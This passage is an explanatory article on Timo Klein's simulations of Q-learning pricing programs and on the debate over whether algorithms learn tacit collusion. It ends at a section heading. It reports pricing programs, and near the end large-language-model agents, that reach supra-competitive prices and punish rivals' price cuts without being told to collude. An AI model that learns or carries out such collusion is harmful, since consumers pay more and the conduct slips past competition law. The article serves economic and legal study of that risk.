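# Timo Klein on whether pricing algorithms can learn to collude

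## Timo Klein and the question he took up

Timo Klein, a Dutch competition economist, showed in computer simulations that two self-learning pricing programs often settle on prices above the level that competition would produce. The programs were instructed only to maximise their own profit and could not communicate. When they had only a few prices to choose from, they often kept prices high as human cartels do, with each program holding its price while the other did and cutting it for a time if the other undercut.

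Klein did this work as a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, where he wrote his dissertation under Maarten Pieter Schinkel between 2016 and 2020. Schinkel has since co-written a critical study of the same kind of algorithm, published in *Management Science* (Tinbergen Institute, *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition*, 2026). Klein spent five months, from October 2018, as a trainee with the chief economist's team in the European Commission's competition department. In April 2020 he joined Oxera, an economics consultancy that advises companies and regulators, and a few months later he began teaching one day a week at Utrecht University. Oxera's profile *Dr Timo Klein*, whose latest entries date from 2025, lists him as a senior consultant there and an assistant professor at Utrecht.

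Klein is known for *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018), which first circulated as a discussion paper. He revised it in November 2020, and the *RAND Journal of Economics* published it in 2021. In July 2020 he also wrote a shorter essay for competition practitioners, *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), which responds directly to the sceptics. Since then he has written mostly about merger control, market definition, exclusivity rules in sport, and the exchange of list prices among truck makers. His casework is similarly broad. An earlier CV, Oxera's *Dr Timo Klein* (2021), includes work for truck manufacturers after the EU trucks case and for a large bank in litigation over a foreign-exchange cartel.

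### Collusion and the law

Two hypothetical online booksellers stock the same novel. Each pays £10 for a copy and prices in whole pounds. Ten customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices match, and none will pay more than £15. If both shops charge £11, each makes a profit of £5 a day. Neither can do better by changing its price alone, because at £10 it would make no profit and at £12 it would lose every customer. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own. Both shops would rather charge £15 and make £25 each. But on any single day that is not an equilibrium, because a shop that drops its price to £14 gets all ten customers and makes £40.

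Future profit can give each shop a reason to keep its price at £15. Suppose each shop charges £15 for as long as both have always done so, and £11 for ever once either has charged less. A shop that undercuts the other gains £15 that day and loses £20 on every later day. Whether the later losses deter it depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to profit one period later relative to profit now. Keeping the price at £15 is worth 25/(1 − δ) in total, while undercutting is worth 40 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price is at least as profitable when δ is 3/7 (about 0.43) or more. A shop that can change its prices daily will normally value tomorrow's profit far more highly than that.

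This is a reward-punishment strategy, and Joseph Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion by it. Supra-competitive prices (prices above the level that competition between the firms would produce) are not enough because, as he notes, firms could get them without colluding by lobbying the government for a price floor. The punishment has to cost the undercutting firm more than it gained. It also has to be credible, meaning that the other firm would still want to carry it out when the moment came. In the bookshop example it is credible because £11 is a shop's best reply to a rival charging £11. The punishment need not be permanent, since a short price war followed by a return to £15 can also deter undercutting.

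Competition law does not forbid such conduct in itself. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, as courts now read it, and Article 101 of the EU treaty are aimed at agreements between competitors. Judges have described an agreement as a "meeting of minds", which sounds like a mental state, but Harrington observes that successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence of overt communication. If the two booksellers' managers agree by email to charge £15, that is explicit collusion and is illegal. If each merely watches the other's website, sees that the other matches every price cut, and stops cutting, customers may pay the same £15, but the collusion is tacit and generally legal.

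There are practical reasons for drawing the line there. In Klein's account, human collusion has three stages: competitors communicate, they adopt the collusive conduct, and prices rise. Communication leaves evidence, but the conduct exists mostly in the managers' heads, where no authority can observe it, and changes in costs or demand could equally explain a rise in prices. Tacit collusion is also hard to remedy. Klein quotes Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in a 1988 appeal ruling that tacit collusion is undesirable but that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors will react.

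Learning software challenges this arrangement. Harrington's paper begins with two competitors, perhaps booksellers, whose managers independently adopt pricing programs that neither understands. Profits fall at first, but then prices rise and settle above the competitive level, and both managers are pleased and keep the software. Nobody has communicated or agreed to anything, and Harrington argues that existing US law does not cover the outcome. He assumed, however, that learning programs can produce it. Klein asked whether they can, and how. He calls the phenomenon autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning collusion that pricing algorithms learn without being instructed to collude and without communicating.

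### Which algorithms could learn to collude

Klein argues that much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating all pricing software as one thing. He divides it into three types.

Simple pricing rules tie a firm's price to something it can observe, such as a competitor's price or its own stock. Amazon offers its sellers tools that do this. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs drove a biology textbook on Amazon, *The Making of a Fly*, to 23 million dollars a copy. One program priced the book 25% above the competitor's price each day, while the competitor's program matched prices. This was an accident, not collusion. Such rules don't learn, so any collusion has to come from the people who write them. In the Topkins and GB Eye–Trod cases of 2015 and 2016, for example, American and British authorities found that online poster sellers had used pricing algorithms to carry out a price-fixing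 agreement. The authorities had the sellers' emails, and applying the law was straightforward.

One-period optimisers, which Klein calls static optimisation algorithms, learn how profit depends on price, often by trying slightly higher and lower prices. They then choose the price with the highest estimated profit in the current period. A program of this type running one of the bookshops would choose £40 today over £25 today, because its calculation leaves out the rival's retaliation tomorrow. It therefore cannot learn the threat that makes a high price stable.

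Long-run optimisers, or dynamic optimisation algorithms, take that retaliation into account. They learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most profit over time, given how competitors respond. Q-learning, the method Klein used, is a simple example. It keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and updates the table as results come in. It can in principle learn that undercutting a rival leads to a run of low-profit days, and that punishing a rival's price cut raises its own long-run profit. Klein therefore concluded that only long-run optimisers can learn collusion proper.

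Simpler types of pricing program can also harm consumers. Klein explains in his survey of the literature that a one-period optimiser that ignores competitors may underestimate how many customers a higher price will drive away, and so price too high by mistake. If two such programs happen to always raise and lower their prices together as they experiment, neither learns what it would gain by undercutting the other. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have shown in theory that even fixed rules can raise prices when one firm commits to reacting faster than another. In all these cases consumers pay more, but no program deters another by threatening punishment. The distinction matters for the law because a remedy for a faulty demand estimate may not prevent retaliation.

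Other writers use "algorithmic collusion" more loosely than Klein does. Fisher (2025) notes that the term covers several overlapping practices and that only some writers reserve it for the autonomous kind. Research has moved on from Q-learning to pricing agents built on large language models. These agents don't fit neatly into Klein's scheme, because they get their abilities from huge quantities of text rather than from trial and error in a market.

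### The dispute before Klein's paper

Lawyers gave the first warnings. In his 2016 article *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller*, Salil Mehra described how firms were delegating pricing and the monitoring of competitors to software, and argued that this would worsen existing weaknesses in antitrust law and create new ones. *Coming to a Mall Near You*, Temple Law's summary of his argument, treats the concept of agreement as central to the problem. The same year, Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke made the case to a wider public in their book *Virtual Competition*. They argued that algorithms would make it easier for people to run a cartel, and might eventually learn to avoid competition on their own, leaving authorities with no unlawful act to prosecute.

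In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a note to the OECD, Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) wrote that the risk of collusion was confined to concentrated markets with similar products and visible prices, where firms can retaliate credibly and neither new entrants nor powerful buyers can disrupt the collusion. They considered speed the most important factor in such markets. If a petrol station cuts its price by a cent and its neighbours' software matches the cut within milliseconds, the discount wins almost no customers, so the station has little reason to offer it. They thought such fast matching could extend tacit collusion from markets with two sellers to markets with five or six.

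Their evidence came from petrol markets. In Chile, stations' margins rose by 10% on average after a 2012 rule required them to post prices on a government website. After Germany introduced real-time price reporting, petrol prices were 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents higher than in a comparison group. In Perth, Australia, where stations had to publish the next day's prices, the market leader BP experimented until its rivals adopted a weekly pattern of price jumps on Thursdays. It took the firms 12 years to coordinate in this way. These studies measured the effect of publishing prices, and they support the claim that transparency can soften competition in a concentrated market. They did not test whether learning software that sets prices could find its own way to collusion.

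Two sceptical economists, Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis, focused on that gap. They accepted that algorithms might be very good at enforcing a collusive arrangement but asked how they would arrive at one. In the bookshop example, the threat of a price war can sustain £13 or £14 as well as £15 with the same discount factor, and each price can go with a long or short punishment. All of these combinations are equilibria. Ezrachi and Stucke had joked about two neural networks and one Nash equilibrium that meet in an online pub and strike up a silent friendship. In Kühn and Tadelis's version, the networks meet an endless range of equilibria and can only say "huh?". If one shop aims for £15 and the other for £13, the first sees itself undercut and starts a price war, although neither meant to cheat. Human cartels avoid such misunderstandings by talking.

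The objection is well grounded in economic theory. Joseph Farrell points out in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that the standard models of repeated competition explain how firms stick to a common understanding, but assume that they have one. Farrell adds a qualification that somewhat helps the other side. Firms that adopt punishment strategies on purpose need to coordinate them carefully, but responses without that purpose may not require such coordination. Retaliation that a program had found by trial and error would arguably belong in the second group.

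In *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018), Ulrich Schwalbe drew on computer science and on laboratory experiments with human players. He wrote that legal scholars had generally assumed algorithmic collusion was possible and exceptionally easy, but that the research suggested it was neither quick nor inevitable. Klein summarises Schwalbe, Kühn and Tadelis as arguing that firms can realistically solve the coordination problem only through some form of illegal communication. Every known case had involved unlawful conduct by people, which fitted that view. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in 2017 that automated systems reaching a meeting of minds were still science fiction, though she wanted authorities to be ready if that changed.

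Klein accepted the record but rejected the inference drawn from it. Tacit collusion is hard to document, so a lack of cases is weak evidence that it does not occur. The laboratory evidence is also limited, because it concerns people, who play a game a modest number of times, while a program can play it hundreds of thousands of times. Theory could not settle whether so much repetition could take the place of conversation. Under mild conditions, a Q-learning program will find the best reply to a competitor with a fixed strategy. That guarantee no longer holds when both sides are learning, because each is adapting to a competitor whose strategy keeps changing.

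Simulation was the obvious way to study the question, but earlier simulations had not settled whether algorithms could learn to collude. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak reported that Q-learning programs competing over quantities reached supra-competitive outcomes even when they had no memory of past play. Programs without memory cannot punish each other, so high prices in a simulation could be a by-product of poor learning. To answer Kühn and Tadelis, Klein had to show that his programs would retaliate against a price cut and that neither program could do better by behaving differently.

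## What Klein's simulation did and found

### The market

Klein needed a market simple enough for him to calculate a firm's best strategy exactly, so he borrowed one from Maskin and Tirole's 1988 article *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*. Two firms sell identical products and take turns setting prices, firm 1 in odd-numbered periods and firm 2 in even-numbered ones. Each price stays in force until the firm's next turn. Prices are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and Klein's main simulation allows seven of them: 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1.

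Production costs nothing. The cheaper firm serves the whole market and sells 1 − p units at price p, while firms with equal prices split those sales. If both charge 3/6, customers buy half a unit per period and each firm earns 3/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125. No other pair of prices gives a higher joint profit, so 3/6 is the price a monopolist or a perfect cartel would choose.

Most models of repeated competition have firms set their prices simultaneously. Klein thought this unrealistic for software, because competing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same moment or to lack information about each other's current prices. He had his programs take turns instead, which also reduces what each has to remember. On its turn, a firm needs only its rival's current price to work out its immediate profit, and Klein gave his programs only that. They can still retaliate, because a program can respond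 to a price cut on its next turn without any record of earlier prices. In the simultaneous-pricing study by Calvano and colleagues, the programs had to remember past prices in order to collude. Strict alternation does not seem essential. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let programs update at random times and found that collusion held up well if each could see the other's current price.

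### How the programs learned

Each program's Q-learning table has one entry for every combination of a rival's price and a price of its own, 49 in all. The entry Q(p, s) estimates the total discounted profit from charging p when the rival is charging s and then choosing as well as possible from the next turn on. All entries start at zero. Once the program has charged p and the rival has responded with a price s′, the program revises that one entry:

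Q(p, s) ← (1 − α) × Q(p, s) + α × [π(p, s) + δ × π(p, s′) + δ² × max Q(p′, s′)]

The learning rate α, which Klein set at 0.3, determines how far the new estimate in square brackets replaces the old one. The new estimate has three parts. The first, π(p, s), is the profit in the period when the program sets its price. The second is the profit one period later, when the rival has moved but the program's price is still in force, multiplied by the discount factor δ, which Klein set at 0.95. The third is the highest entry in the table for the rival's new price, which is the program's current estimate of everything it can earn from its next turn onwards. The program multiplies this estimate by δ² because that turn is two periods away.

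Suppose all entries are still zero, both prices are 3/6, and neither program changes its price. The new estimate is 0.125 + 0.95 × 0.125 + 0 = 0.24375, and the entry becomes 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.24375 = 0.073125. If both programs kept charging 3/6, repeated updates would bring the entry close to 2.5, the discounted value of earning 0.125 forever.

The estimate for undercutting can be higher or lower than this, depending on how the rival responds. If the program charges 2/6 and the rival stays at 3/6, the program has the whole market for two periods, and the new estimate is 0.2222 + 0.95 × 0.2222 = 0.4333. If the rival drops to 1/6, the program earns nothing in the second period and the estimate is only 0.2222, less than the 0.24375 from leaving the price alone. Undercutting ends up with a low entry only if low profits have tended to follow it, and nothing in the program represents a threat or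 an understanding with the rival.

To discover such things, a program has to try prices that do not look best. At each turn it either explores, choosing any of the seven prices at random, or picks the price with the highest entry. The probability of exploring starts at 100% and halves about every 25,000 periods, falling to 0.1% halfway through a run of 500,000 periods and 0.0001% at the end.

Exploration has to fade because a program cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, as Frick (2026) explains in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. Such a rival does not punish price cuts. Learning is also slow because each update changes a single entry. At one price change an hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years. Frick's more advanced programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods in a market with simultaneous pricing, but the punishments they learned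 made undercutting unprofitable in only 36% of his simulations.

### The competitive benchmark

If identical firms set their prices once and simultaneously, competition pushes the price down to cost or one step above it. Maskin and Tirole proved that if firms take turns instead and are patient enough, they will not stay at cost, because either firm can raise its price and give the other a reason to raise its own by less. They found two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the price stays at a fixed level because each firm would respond to a cut with a price war. In the other, the firms undercut each other step by step until one of them jumps back to a high price, a pattern known as an Edgeworth price cycle. Klein approximated the most competitive of these cycles and used the result as his benchmark.

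With seven prices, the firms in this cycle set 4/6, 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0 in turn, and then one of them returns to 4/6. When it does, their joint profit that period is 0, because the other firm is still charging 0 and has all the customers. Together they earn 9/36, 8/36 and 5/36 at the next three prices, and nothing at 0. That totals 22/36 over five periods, an average of 0.1222 per period, or 0.0611 for each firm. Each would earn about twice as much, 0.125, at the monopoly price.

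Klein counts a run as a collusive equilibrium if it ends in a Nash equilibrium with profits above this benchmark of 0.0611. This definition is slightly too broad for such a coarse grid. If both firms always charge 1/6, each earns 0.0694, and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. But they don't need the threat of punishment to sustain that price, because the only lower price is 0, at which a firm earns nothing. The results below suggest that very few runs ended this way.

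### Results with seven prices

Klein ran the simulation 1,000 times. Average profits ended up clearly above the competitive benchmark but below the joint maximum. The detailed results come from his November 2020 revision, and he reports the same main findings in the abstract of his 2021 article.

Klein also checked whether each program was doing as well as it could against the other. He froze one program's table at the end of a run, calculated the best possible response to it, and compared that with what the other program had learned, then swapped their roles. In 667 of the 1,000 runs, each program's strategy was a best response to the other's, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium. The market price was constant in all 667, and in 241 of them the firms earned the maximum joint profit. In the other 333 runs, at least one program could have done better, and prices generally drifted down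 and then jumped up again.

In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) repeated the simulation with Klein's settings and grouped the runs by the prices at which they settled.

| Outcome | Runs out of 1,000 | Average profit per firm and period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of about 2/6 | 420 | 0.110 |
| Fixed price of 3/6 (monopoly price) | 252 | 0.125 |
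| Fixed price of 4/6 | 33 | 0.111 |
| Price cycles | 295 | 0.094 |

The number of runs at the monopoly price, 252, is close to Klein's 241, and chance could easily explain the difference. The average price in the largest group is so close to 2/6 that no more than a handful of its runs can have settled at 1/6. In the 33 runs at 4/6, the programs charged more than a monopolist would and earned less as a result.

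These results partly answer Kühn and Tadelis. In about two-thirds of Klein's runs, the programs settled on one equilibrium without communicating. But they had no reliable way of finding the most profitable one, whereas two cartel managers who could talk would be unlikely to choose 2/6 when 3/6 was available. According to Siegieda, the outcome of a run depended on chance events during early exploration.

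### The forced-deviation test

Klein tested whether punishment was keeping the price high. He took the 241 runs that had ended in equilibrium at the monopoly price, forced firm 1 to cut its price, and let both programs respond as they had learned to. Calvano and colleagues had used the same kind of test.

On average, the cut set off a downward price spiral. Firm 1 earned more in the period of the cut but lost more than that afterwards, and prices returned to the monopoly level within a few periods. In each individual run, the price jumped straight back up after several periods of low prices. Because the jump came at different times in different runs, Klein's averages misleadingly show a gradual recovery.

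An example from Maskin and Tirole, who used the same seven prices, shows why undercutting does not pay. Both firms are charging 3/6 when firm 1 cuts its price to 2/6.

| Period | Move | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 1's profit without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1 cuts to 2/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 0.222 | 0.125 |
| 2 | Firm 2 cuts to 1/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.125 |
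| 3 | Firm 1 returns to 3/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | Firm 2 returns to 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Over the first three periods, firm 1 earns 0.222 instead of the 0.375 it would have earned without the price cut. With Klein's discount factor of 0.95, the figures are 0.222 and 0.357, and the cut would be profitable only if the discount factor were below about 0.51. This price path comes from theory, not from one of Klein's runs, but the price war and sudden recovery follow the pattern he found.

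Klein reports this test only for the 241 runs at the monopoly price. For the equilibria at 2/6 and 4/6, the evidence is indirect but fairly strong. A firm that undercuts a shared price of 2/6 raises its immediate profit from 0.111 to 0.139, and it would keep the extra profit if the rival never reacted. If undercutting is still unprofitable overall, the rival's learned response must be the reason.

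It is less certain whether the punishment is credible. In Maskin and Tirole's fixed-price equilibrium, firms in a price war choose at random between staying at the low price and returning to the high one, with probabilities that make each of them willing to continue the war. Klein's programs cannot randomise once exploration has faded, because they always choose the price with the highest entry. He acknowledges that they can therefore reach a Nash equilibrium but not the stricter kind, in which each firm's response would be the best one in every situation, including a price war that never happens. Harrington's definition of collusion requires a threat that a firm would want to carry out, whereas Klein showed only that his programs do carry theirs out.

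### Other learning settings

The result held across a range of learning rates, though profits and the share of Nash equilibria generally fell as the rate approached 0, where a program learns too slowly, or 1, where it forgets too quickly. A rate of 0.3 was a good compromise. Klein found much the same when he held one firm's learning rate constant and varied the other's.

The discount factor had a larger effect. When it was low, the programs consistently settled on the equilibrium of one-off competition, with prices at or just above cost. This fits the view that later losses sustain the high prices. As Klein raised the discount factor, average profits rose, but the share of runs ending in a Nash equilibrium fell. When the discount factor was very close to 1, learning broke down because old estimates of future profit carried too much weight.

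Klein also let each program see both its own previous price and its rival's. This increased the table from 49 entries to 343. Average profits rose moderately, but the programs took longer to learn and reached a Nash equilibrium less often. Klein argues that a longer memory adds little when firms take turns, because a program can already punish a price cut by responding to the rival's current price.

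### Results with a finer price grid

Klein then divided the same price range into 24 intervals, which gave the programs 25 prices to choose from. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, which is about 0.076 on this grid by the same calculation as before. But almost no runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. The programs increasingly settled into Edgeworth price cycles rather than a fixed price. The market price fell slightly in most of the last 100 periods and occasionally jumped sharply. Klein notes that prices often move this way in petrol markets, where economists have long suspected tacit collusion.

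The programs' cycles differ from Maskin and Tirole's in how price wars end. Both firms benefit when a price war ends, but the first to raise its price loses customers to the other for a time, so each would rather wait. In the theory, each firm therefore chooses at random whether to wait or raise its price, so either may go first. In any one of Klein's runs, the same firm always raised its price first, and the other took advantage of it. Typically, one firm earned about as much as it would have under perfect collusion, or even more, while the other earned less.

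These cycles are not equilibria because only the firm with the higher profit was playing its best response. The other firm's program could have earned more against its rival's strategy but had not learned how.

Only Klein's coarse-grid result is about collusive equilibria. There, two programs reached high prices that neither could profitably abandon, and where he tested them, they punished a price cut. On the fine grid, customers still paid more than they would have under competition, but one firm could have earned more by pricing differently. If its manager noticed and installed a better program, the high prices might not last, though the simulation does not show what would happen.

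Which grid is closer to real pricing depends on the seller. A bookshop that considers every whole-pence price from £10 to £15 has 501 options, far more than Klein's fine grid, while one that uses only prices ending in 99p has five in that range.

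## Whether the algorithms really collude

Like Klein, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found collusion in a simulation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, they had two Q-learning programs set their prices simultaneously. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) raise the most detailed objections in *Artificial Collusion*. They examined Calvano's program and extended their conclusions to similar ones, including Klein's, but some of their objections apply to Klein's experiment much more than others do.

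### The evidence for collusion

Calvano's two firms sell similar but not identical products, so a firm that undercuts its rival wins only some of the rival's customers. Each program chooses from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remembers what both firms charged in the previous period. Its table has 3,375 entries, compared with 49 in Klein's main simulation. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each learning setting and ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

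They report profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. It ranged from 70% to 90% across the learning settings. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85%, falling to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When they forced one program to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price in response, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The firm whose program was forced to cut its price was worse off in more than 95% of cases.

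High prices also largely disappeared when punishment could not work. Programs without memory earned little more than the competitive profit. As in Klein's experiment, programs that gave little weight to future profits did not do much better, with a profit gain of only 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. If poor learning alone had kept prices high, these changes should have mattered much less.

### High prices without a working threat

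Den Boer and colleagues simplified Calvano's market until they could list every possible strategy. Each firm could charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price. A program that remembers both firms' last prices then faces four situations and has 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs. Only three strategies formed an equilibrium when both firms used them:

- Always charge the low price.
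- Charge the high price until anyone charges the low one, then charge the low price for ever.
- Charge the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise.

The last two punish undercutting, and the researchers counted them as collusive. About 43% of their 1,000 runs ended in one of them, nearly always the last. Another 3.6% ended with both firms always charging the low price. In the remaining 53% or so, at least one program could have done better. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices came from runs that had not reached a collusive equilibrium.

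The researchers concluded that Q-learning does not "systematically" learn to collude, by which they meant that it does not do so with certainty. That is a demanding standard, because a competition authority would have reason to worry about software that colluded in four markets out of ten. The share rose to 54% when exploration faded ten times more slowly. But the result confirms that a high average price alone cannot establish collusion.

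A price war after a forced price cut doesn't prove collusion either. In another example, both firms start at the high price. Firm 2 responds to being undercut by charging the low price once, while firm 1, after undercutting, keeps its price low for one more period. If an experimenter forces firm 1 to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the one after. This looks like successful punishment, because the cut loses firm 1 money at any discount factor above about 0.27. But the two strategies are not an equilibrium. Firm 1 never responds when firm 2 undercuts it, so firm 2 could earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338 by always charging the low price.

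This example does little to weaken Klein's result, because a pair like this would have failed his best-reply check. All 241 runs with a forced price cut had passed that check. Calvano and colleagues also compared their programs with best replies, and reported an equilibrium in about half the sessions in their main setting.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) casts doubt on Calvano's figure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano's market, switched learning off, and calculated the most profitable plan against each program. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano had found. But the best plan, which could involve many price changes, raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already playing their best replies in only one pair. In five further pairs, trained until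 they met Calvano's own stopping rule, firms could still gain 10.4% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that Calvano's check could miss a longer plan because it covered only single changes of price.

Klein's check was stricter because it allowed a firm to choose any sequence of later prices, including ones that exploit reactions the rival never shows in normal play. So his 667 equilibrium runs are firmer evidence than Calvano's. They probably passed the stricter check because his programs had much less to learn. Calvano's programs tried each entry in their tables about 20 times through random exploration alone, whereas Klein's, by a similar count, tried each one well over a hundred times. With 25 prices, Klein's programs almost never reached an equilibrium either.

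The audit also found that Calvano's programs punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A manager trying to protect a high price would have no reason to punish a rival for charging more. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern whatever prices the firms started from. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that nothing enforces the high prices, which last only because neither program tries the plan that would be profitable.

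Klein does not report forcing a program to raise its price, so his programs may be just as indiscriminate, punishing price rises as well as cuts. But Harrington's definition of collusion requires that punishment make undercutting unprofitable, and it does in Klein's equilibrium runs, even if the programs also punish other price changes.

### Learning takes too long

The objection about time applies to Klein's programs as much as to Calvano's. Both used a discount factor of 0.95. Den Boer and colleagues calculated that, with this factor, a firm's earnings after period 165 in Calvano's market make up less than 0.1% of the total value of its profits. Calvano's programs took between about 400,000 and several million periods to settle, and Klein's ran for 500,000.

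In the periods that do count, the programs set prices almost entirely at random, but their profits can still look collusive. Random choices from Calvano's 15 prices average 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47, and earn 27% more than the competitive profit. When den Boer and colleagues centred the range on the competitive price, random pricing earned 22% to 26% less than the competitive profit. The problem is milder in Klein's market. At period 165 his programs still choose more than 99% of their prices at random, and random pricing earns each firm about 0.069 per period, slightly more than his competitive benchmark of 0.061.

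The two-price model helps to explain the delay. The strategy that most of the collusive runs reached became an equilibrium only after about 12,300 periods, when the programs were choosing fewer than 29% of their prices at random. Both programs then had to try the high price at the same time, often several times, before either learned that it was profitable. The chance that this would happen through exploration was about 2% per period at that point and less than 0.01% by period 40,000.

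But the figure of 165 periods overstates the difficulty because it applies the program's discount factor to the firm itself. No real firm values profit an hour from now 5% less than profit now. Den Boer and colleagues themselves note that a discount factor of 0.9999 suits a firm that reprices daily when the annual interest rate is 3.7%, which extends the relevant horizon to about 84,500 periods. Klein points out that a firm whose prices change very often may have to give its program a lower discount factor than its own, or the program will not learn properly.

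Klein's result still doesn't describe real markets. With hourly repricing, his programs would take 57 years to finish learning, and no manager would wait that long. Calvano and colleagues found that profits start to rise well before learning is complete, but the wait would still be very long.

### Why both firms would choose the same program

Klein and Calvano gave both firms the same type of program and started both programs at the same time. A real firm chooses its own software and may not know what its rival will use. To test whether a firm would choose Q-learning, den Boer and colleagues set Calvano's program against Exp3, a well-known alternative that does not use the rival's prices. Exp3 keeps score of how much each of its own prices has earned and chooses the high-scoring ones more often. Its total profit is guaranteed to be at most a known amount below what the best fixed price would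 have earned.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the two programs did about equally well, since neither had enough time to learn much. The gap between them grew as the discount factor rose. The table shows a firm's discounted profit at 0.9999, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

| Firm's own program | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 49% | 26% |
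| Exp3 | 62% | 37% |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses, but both firms would earn more if they both used Q-learning than if they both used Exp3. The choice of software is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, like the booksellers' choice of price. Den Boer and colleagues argue that it makes sense for a firm to choose Q-learning only if it knows its rival will do the same, and that this would take coordination.

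The experiment is less conclusive about programs that have finished learning. It covers roughly the first 84,500 periods, at the end of which Calvano's program is still choosing about 71% of its prices at random. Exp3 therefore beat a program that was mostly experimenting, and the result does not show how it would fare against one that had learned to punish. Still, a firm that adopted Q-learning would have to get through the costly early phase. Klein did not test his program against a different kind of competitor, though he does mention that rivals could end up with the same software without agreeing to, by buying it from the same supplier. They would still have to start it at about the same time to reproduce his conditions.

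The sceptics' position has shifted slightly since 2022. Their working paper concluded that Q-learning had not been shown to collude. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, in *Management Science*, accepts that the algorithm can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that don't matter to the firm. It also argues that the amount of synchronisation needed between competitors suggests an explicit cartel agreement. The working paper says that colluding software can certainly be built, and cites two programs that den Boer and his co-authors designed. Such software would need to recognise whether a rival's high price is an invitation to collude or a mistake to exploit.

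### Other markets and other programs

Klein had conceded much of this in his November 2020 revision. He called Q-learning a proof of concept and thought it unlikely that any firm prices with Q-learning alone. It needs many periods of costly experimentation, may have to learn again when costs or demand change or a competitor enters, and isn't guaranteed to reach any particular outcome. He suggested training the algorithms in a simulated market before using them, or building in some knowledge of demand. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that simulated training would help much, because a firm can learn how its customers respond to prices only by dealing with them.

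Changes in the market make collusion harder. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and fewer than 10% of sessions reached an equilibrium. Gonzalo Ballestero added randomly changing costs to Klein's model. Profits stayed above the competitive level, but collusive outcomes became harder to reach as costs became less predictable.

Finer price grids may be a bigger problem, though the evidence conflicts. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the average price with 100 prices was 24% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, down from 64% with 15 prices. They measured prices rather than profits, and they stopped training after two million periods regardless of grid size, which may account for much of the difference.

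Better learning methods address the problem of slow learning more directly. Frick used neural networks, which can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices and do not need a list of permitted prices. His programs maximise average profit, so he did not have to choose a discount factor for training. They needed 50,000 periods, which at one price change an hour would take about six years instead of several decades.

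They colluded less successfully than Calvano's, however. The profit gain averaged about 30%, less than the 40% that random pricing would have earned in the same market. Undercutting did not pay in 36% of tests, but that figure is hard to interpret on its own because the share was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were close to the competitive level and a firm had little to gain by undercutting. Where undercutting did pay, though, it usually raised profit by only a few hundredths of a percent, so a firm would have had little reason to replace the program.

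More sophisticated learning can also restore competition. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied short-sighted programs that worked out, after each period, what every other price would have earned, so they could calculate the immediate gain from undercutting without trying it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that prices fell to the competitive level with these programs.

Pricing agents built on large language models don't need a long period of trial and error in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave such agents a pricing task similar to Calvano's. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and concern about starting a price war appeared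 to be one reason for the high prices. A smaller test of such agents did not find high prices, so the outcome may depend heavily on the model and its instructions. If the result holds up, the objection that learning to collude takes too long no longer applies to these agents, though it still applies to programs that learn from scratch, as Klein's did.

### Coordination between the programs

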